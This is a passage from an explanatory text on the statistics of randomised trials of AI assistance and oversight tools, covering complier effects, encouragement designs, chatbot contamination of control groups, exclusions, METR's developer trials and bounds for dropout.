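If the researchers instead compare everyone who used the tool with everyone who didn't, users find about 61% of faults and non-users 62.5%. The tool appears slightly harmful, although it helps the only people whose behaviour the offer changed. This happens because the strongest reviewers don't use it. The coin flip made the two assigned groups alike, but reviewers chose for themselves whether to use the tool. Exame's *IA aumentou em 26% as tarefas concluídas por desenvolvedores, diz estudo* (2026) describes a real case. In three company experiments with 4,867 developers in total, less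 experienced developers took up an AI coding assistant at higher rates, so comparing users with non-users would partly have compared junior developers with senior ones.

Statisticians call the reviewers in the table's first row compliers. Nobody can pick them out individually, because a user in the tool group might have used something similar anyway. But researchers can work out the average effect of use on them. The other two kinds of reviewer behave the same way in both groups, so they contribute nothing to the 6 points, which must all come from the compliers:

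$$\text{complier effect}=\frac{\bar Y_1-\bar Y_0}{U_1-U_0}=\frac{6}{0.70-0.10}=10\text{ points}.$$

Here $\bar Y_1$ and $\bar Y_0$ are the average detection rates in the tool and control groups, and $U_1$ and $U_0$ are the shares of each group that use such a tool.

Dividing by 0.6 increases the margin of error along with the estimate, so an intention-to-treat effect of 6 points give or take 4 becomes a complier effect of 10 points give or take about 7. The larger number is therefore no stronger as evidence. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends the intention-to-treat effect as the main result and the complier effect as a check. That choice suits an organisation that plans to offer the tool and expects similar uptake. Neither figure is enough for an organisation that plans to make the tool compulsory, because neither shows how it would affect the 30% who ignored it.

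### When the formula gives the wrong answer

The formula is valid only if the offer affects detection solely by changing who uses the tool. Suppose the offer also motivates reviewers, perhaps because they feel managers take their work seriously, and this added motivation accounts for 2 of the 6 points. The effect of use on compliers is then $4/0.6$, or 6.7 points, not 10.

Spillover also biases the formula's estimate. If tips from colleagues raised the control group's detection rate by 2 points and did nothing for the tool group, the difference without spillover would have been 8 points and the complier effect 13.3. In both cases, dividing by 0.6 turns an error of 2 points into one of 3.3, and lower uptake would magnify the error further.

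It also requires that nobody does the opposite of what the researchers assign. A reviewer who resents being in the control group might use a chatbot in protest, though she would have ignored the tool if offered it. Such people are probably rare, but any effect on them enters the formula with the wrong sign.

A more common mistake is to treat use of the tool as all or nothing, which it rarely is. *Principles and Guidelines* gives the example of counting someone as compliant if they used the assigned tool on more than 80% of tasks. Suppose only 35% of the tool group and 5% of controls meet that threshold. The formula then gives $6/0.30$, or 20 points, which is too high because people who used the tool on half their cases also contributed to the 6 points.

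Researchers can avoid this by dividing by the difference in the average share of cases on which each group used such a tool. If the benefit grows in proportion to use, the result is the effect of going from no use to full use. Average use can be much lower than the share of people who used the tool at all. One scenario in *Estimating the Complier Average Causal Effect in Randomised Controlled Trials with Non-Compliance* (2025) simulated a trial of a breathing device worn at night. Half the control group used the device, but most of them used it for only part of the night, so average use across the whole control group was 27.5% of a full night.

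### When everyone may already use the tool

Sometimes researchers can't withhold the tool, for example because it is already part of the company's review software or because managers think removing it would be unsafe. They can then use an encouragement design, in which everyone may use the tool but the researchers randomly choose some reviewers to receive a reminder, a demonstration or training.

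Suppose 50% of the encouraged reviewers use the tool, compared with 30% of the rest, and the encouraged group finds 2 percentage points more of the faults than the rest. The complier effect is $2/0.20$, again 10 points. But the encouragement changed the behaviour of only one reviewer in five, so this trial needs about nine times as many reviewers to estimate the complier effect as precisely as a trial with a 60-point gap in use.

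The result also applies only to people who use the tool when encouraged and not otherwise. Enthusiasts who already used it may gain more, and a reminder may persuade different people to use it than a two-day course would. The trial also cannot estimate the full-access effect, because all its reviewers have access.

Stronger encouragement changes more people's behaviour but is more likely to affect detection directly. A course on a critique tool may teach reviewers what skipped hooks look like, which would help them even if they never opened the tool. Researchers could give the other group a course of the same length on the same kinds of fault, without mentioning the tool. A plain reminder wouldn't teach reviewers about faults, but it may change few people's habits. If the organisation can only encourage people to use the tool, the intention-to-treat effect of that encouragement may be the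 most useful result anyway.

### Control groups with a chatbot

One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed pointed out that patients in a drug trial's control group probably can't get the drug. But anyone with a phone can get an AI assistant, and the risk that control participants will use one grows with the length and realism of the trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial with an internet-only control group that ran for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour laboratory sessions.

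Few trials measure contamination, but *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) does, in an online experiment that gave some participants an AI assistant. During the task, 31% of the control group left the experiment's page, compared with 19% of the group with the assistant. Leaving the page isn't proof of cheating, but the researchers also found direct evidence of possible AI use for 6% of the control group. Another 7% had left the page and shown a sudden jump in word count like those of participants who used the assistant. Even with this contamination, AI use differed between the groups by about 70 percentage points.

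The paper describes its intention-to-treat estimates as conservative, because AI use in the control group narrows the gap between the groups. That is reassuring when testing whether a tool has any benefit, but such contamination also hides harm. If a chatbot leads some control reviewers into the same overreliance as the tool, the trial will understate how much overreliance the tool causes. Contamination would also be harder to detect in an oversight trial, since a reviewer who copies a chatbot's verdict may only have to click "faulty".

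Chatbot use by the control group is contamination only if the trial's question requires a control group without AI. Otherwise, researchers should allow chatbots in both groups and record how much people use them.

### Remedies and their costs

Paskov and colleagues collected several remedies from practitioners. The drawbacks in this table are mostly ones that would arise in an oversight trial:

| Remedy | What it does | Main drawback |
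|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Shows who used AI, and may deter them | Misses a second device, and may make people check more carefully than usual |
| Restricted laptops or blocked websites | Makes AI harder to reach | Doesn't stop phones, and may remove tools that reviewers normally need |
| Separate scheduling | Limits sharing between groups | Doesn't stop anyone from opening a chatbot alone |
| Incentives to comply | Gives people a reason to follow the rules | Rewards concealment if the researchers can't verify compliance |
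| Penalty-free disclosure after the trial | Reveals use that monitoring missed | Depends on honesty and comes too late to prevent anything |

Several interviewees thought researchers should give participants incentives to comply instead of relying only on detecting noncompliance. Contamination may be a smaller problem when participants have little to gain from doing well, but they may then review less carefully than people do at work.

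For a short trial that needs a control group without AI, supervised sessions on restricted laptops, with phones left outside, are probably the best way to prevent AI use. In a trial lasting months at people's own desks, preventing it is unrealistic, and measuring it matters more. Letting people disclose AI use without penalty is easy and improves the estimate of how many controls used it, which goes into the complier formula. If 10% of controls admit to using a chatbot but 20% used one, the complier effect in the first example is $6/0.5$, or 12 points instead of 10.

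### Why removing violators can make things worse

Some practitioners proposed removing from the data anyone who breaks the rules. In the invented example, researchers do this because controls who use a tool anyway hide part of its benefit. These controls, 10% of the group, are the weakest reviewers, perhaps because struggling reviewers are the most tempted. Removing them raises the control group's detection rate from 59% to 60%. Equally weak reviewers remain in the tool group, where using the tool breaks no rule, so the measured effect falls from 6 points to 5 and understates the benefit even more.

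A per-protocol analysis also removes everyone in the tool group who didn't use the tool. The remaining reviewers find 62.9% of faults with the tool and 60% without it, a difference of 2.9 points. With a different mix of reviewers, removing those who broke the protocol could exaggerate the effect instead.

*Principles and Guidelines* asks researchers to preregister any exclusions made after assignment, report the number and reasons, and show the results with and without the excluded people. These steps prevent researchers from choosing exclusions that favour the tool, but they don't make the remaining groups comparable. Excluding people for something measured before assignment, such as failing a test of basic competence, is safe because it affects both groups equally.

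### METR's second developer trial

People may also refuse to take part if they might have to work without AI. In METR's first trial, AI slowed experienced developers down. Its second trial, which began in August 2025, covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. As before, developers proposed their own tasks, and METR then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one.

METR (2026) reports that the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less time (confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both results are compatible with no effect, and METR calls the data an unreliable signal of AI's current effect on productivity.

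More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. The researchers had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably contributed. Among participants who answered a survey, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but two hours with AI.

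If AI cuts the time for half of a developer's tasks by 10% and for the other half by 50%, the average saving is 30%, assuming all the tasks are equally long. If she submits all of the first kind but only half of the second, the average for the submitted tasks is 23%. The trial still compares those tasks fairly, because she chose them before the random draw, but they don't represent her work as a whole.

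METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the true speedup. That is plausible, but it depends on developers knowing which tasks AI speeds up most, and the first trial showed that they could badly misjudge its overall effect. Some developers also found it hard to report their time when they did other work while waiting for an agent.

In February 2026, METR said it was changing the design and listed options without choosing one. Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, might improve compliance. Fixed tasks would stop developers from withholding tasks. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or without AI would reduce selection of tasks, but would deter more developers from taking part and give less precise results. The other options were observational data, questionnaires and tests of AI agents working alone.

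Questionnaires also have selection problems. In METR's (2026) later survey of 349 technical workers, about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, but it suggests that recruiting people to work without AI could become expensive.

Most trials of oversight tools give reviewers a fixed set of cases, so reviewers can't leave out the ones they don't want to check without help. But reviewers who depend most on AI may still decline to join, and the trial then measures the tool's effect on people who can manage without AI.

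### Unequal dropout

Reviewers who leave after assignment are a more serious problem than those who never join, because the groups with and without the tool may lose different people. In METR's second trial, some developers were less likely to finish tasks on which they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the unfinished tasks were the hardest, the remaining times without AI look too short. Equal dropout rates don't guarantee a fair comparison, since one group may lose its weakest reviewers and the other its strongest.

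Researchers can calculate how much the missing results could matter. Suppose a trial assigns 100 reviewers to each group and records whether each one catches a severe planted fault in the final week:

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned | 100 | 100 |
| Still in the trial | 90 | 80 |
| Caught the fault | 63 | 48 |
| Share of those remaining who caught it | 70% | 60% |

In the best case for the tool, all ten people missing from its group would have caught the fault, and none of the 20 missing controls would have. The rates would then be 73% with the tool and 48% without it, a gain of 25 points. In the worst case, none of the ten would have caught it and all 20 controls would have, giving 63% and 68%, a loss of 5 points. The apparent gain is 10 points, but without assumptions about the people who left, the true effect could be anywhere from −5 to +25 points, before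 allowing for chance.

The Lee bounds method gives a narrower range if everyone who would stay without the tool would also stay with it. The 90 people remaining in the tool group then include about ten who would have left without it. If all ten caught the fault, removing them leaves 53 out of 80 who caught it, or 66%. If none did, removing them leaves 63 out of 80, or 79%. The gain over the control group's 60% is therefore between about 6 and 19 points, but this range applies only to reviewers who would have stayed in either group.

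Researchers can also give more weight to remaining reviewers who resemble those who left. This corrects the estimate only if the characteristics the researchers measured account for the difference between those who left and those who stayed.

Researchers should try to prevent missing results. They should keep scoring the work of reviewers who stop using the tool, because those reviewers are still in the trial. They can offer reviewers who do leave a generous fee to judge one last set of cases. They can also ask everyone to work without the tool for a week, so that people who can't tolerate this leave before random assignment. The trial then represents a narrower range of reviewers, but the two groups start out comparable and are more likely to stay that way.
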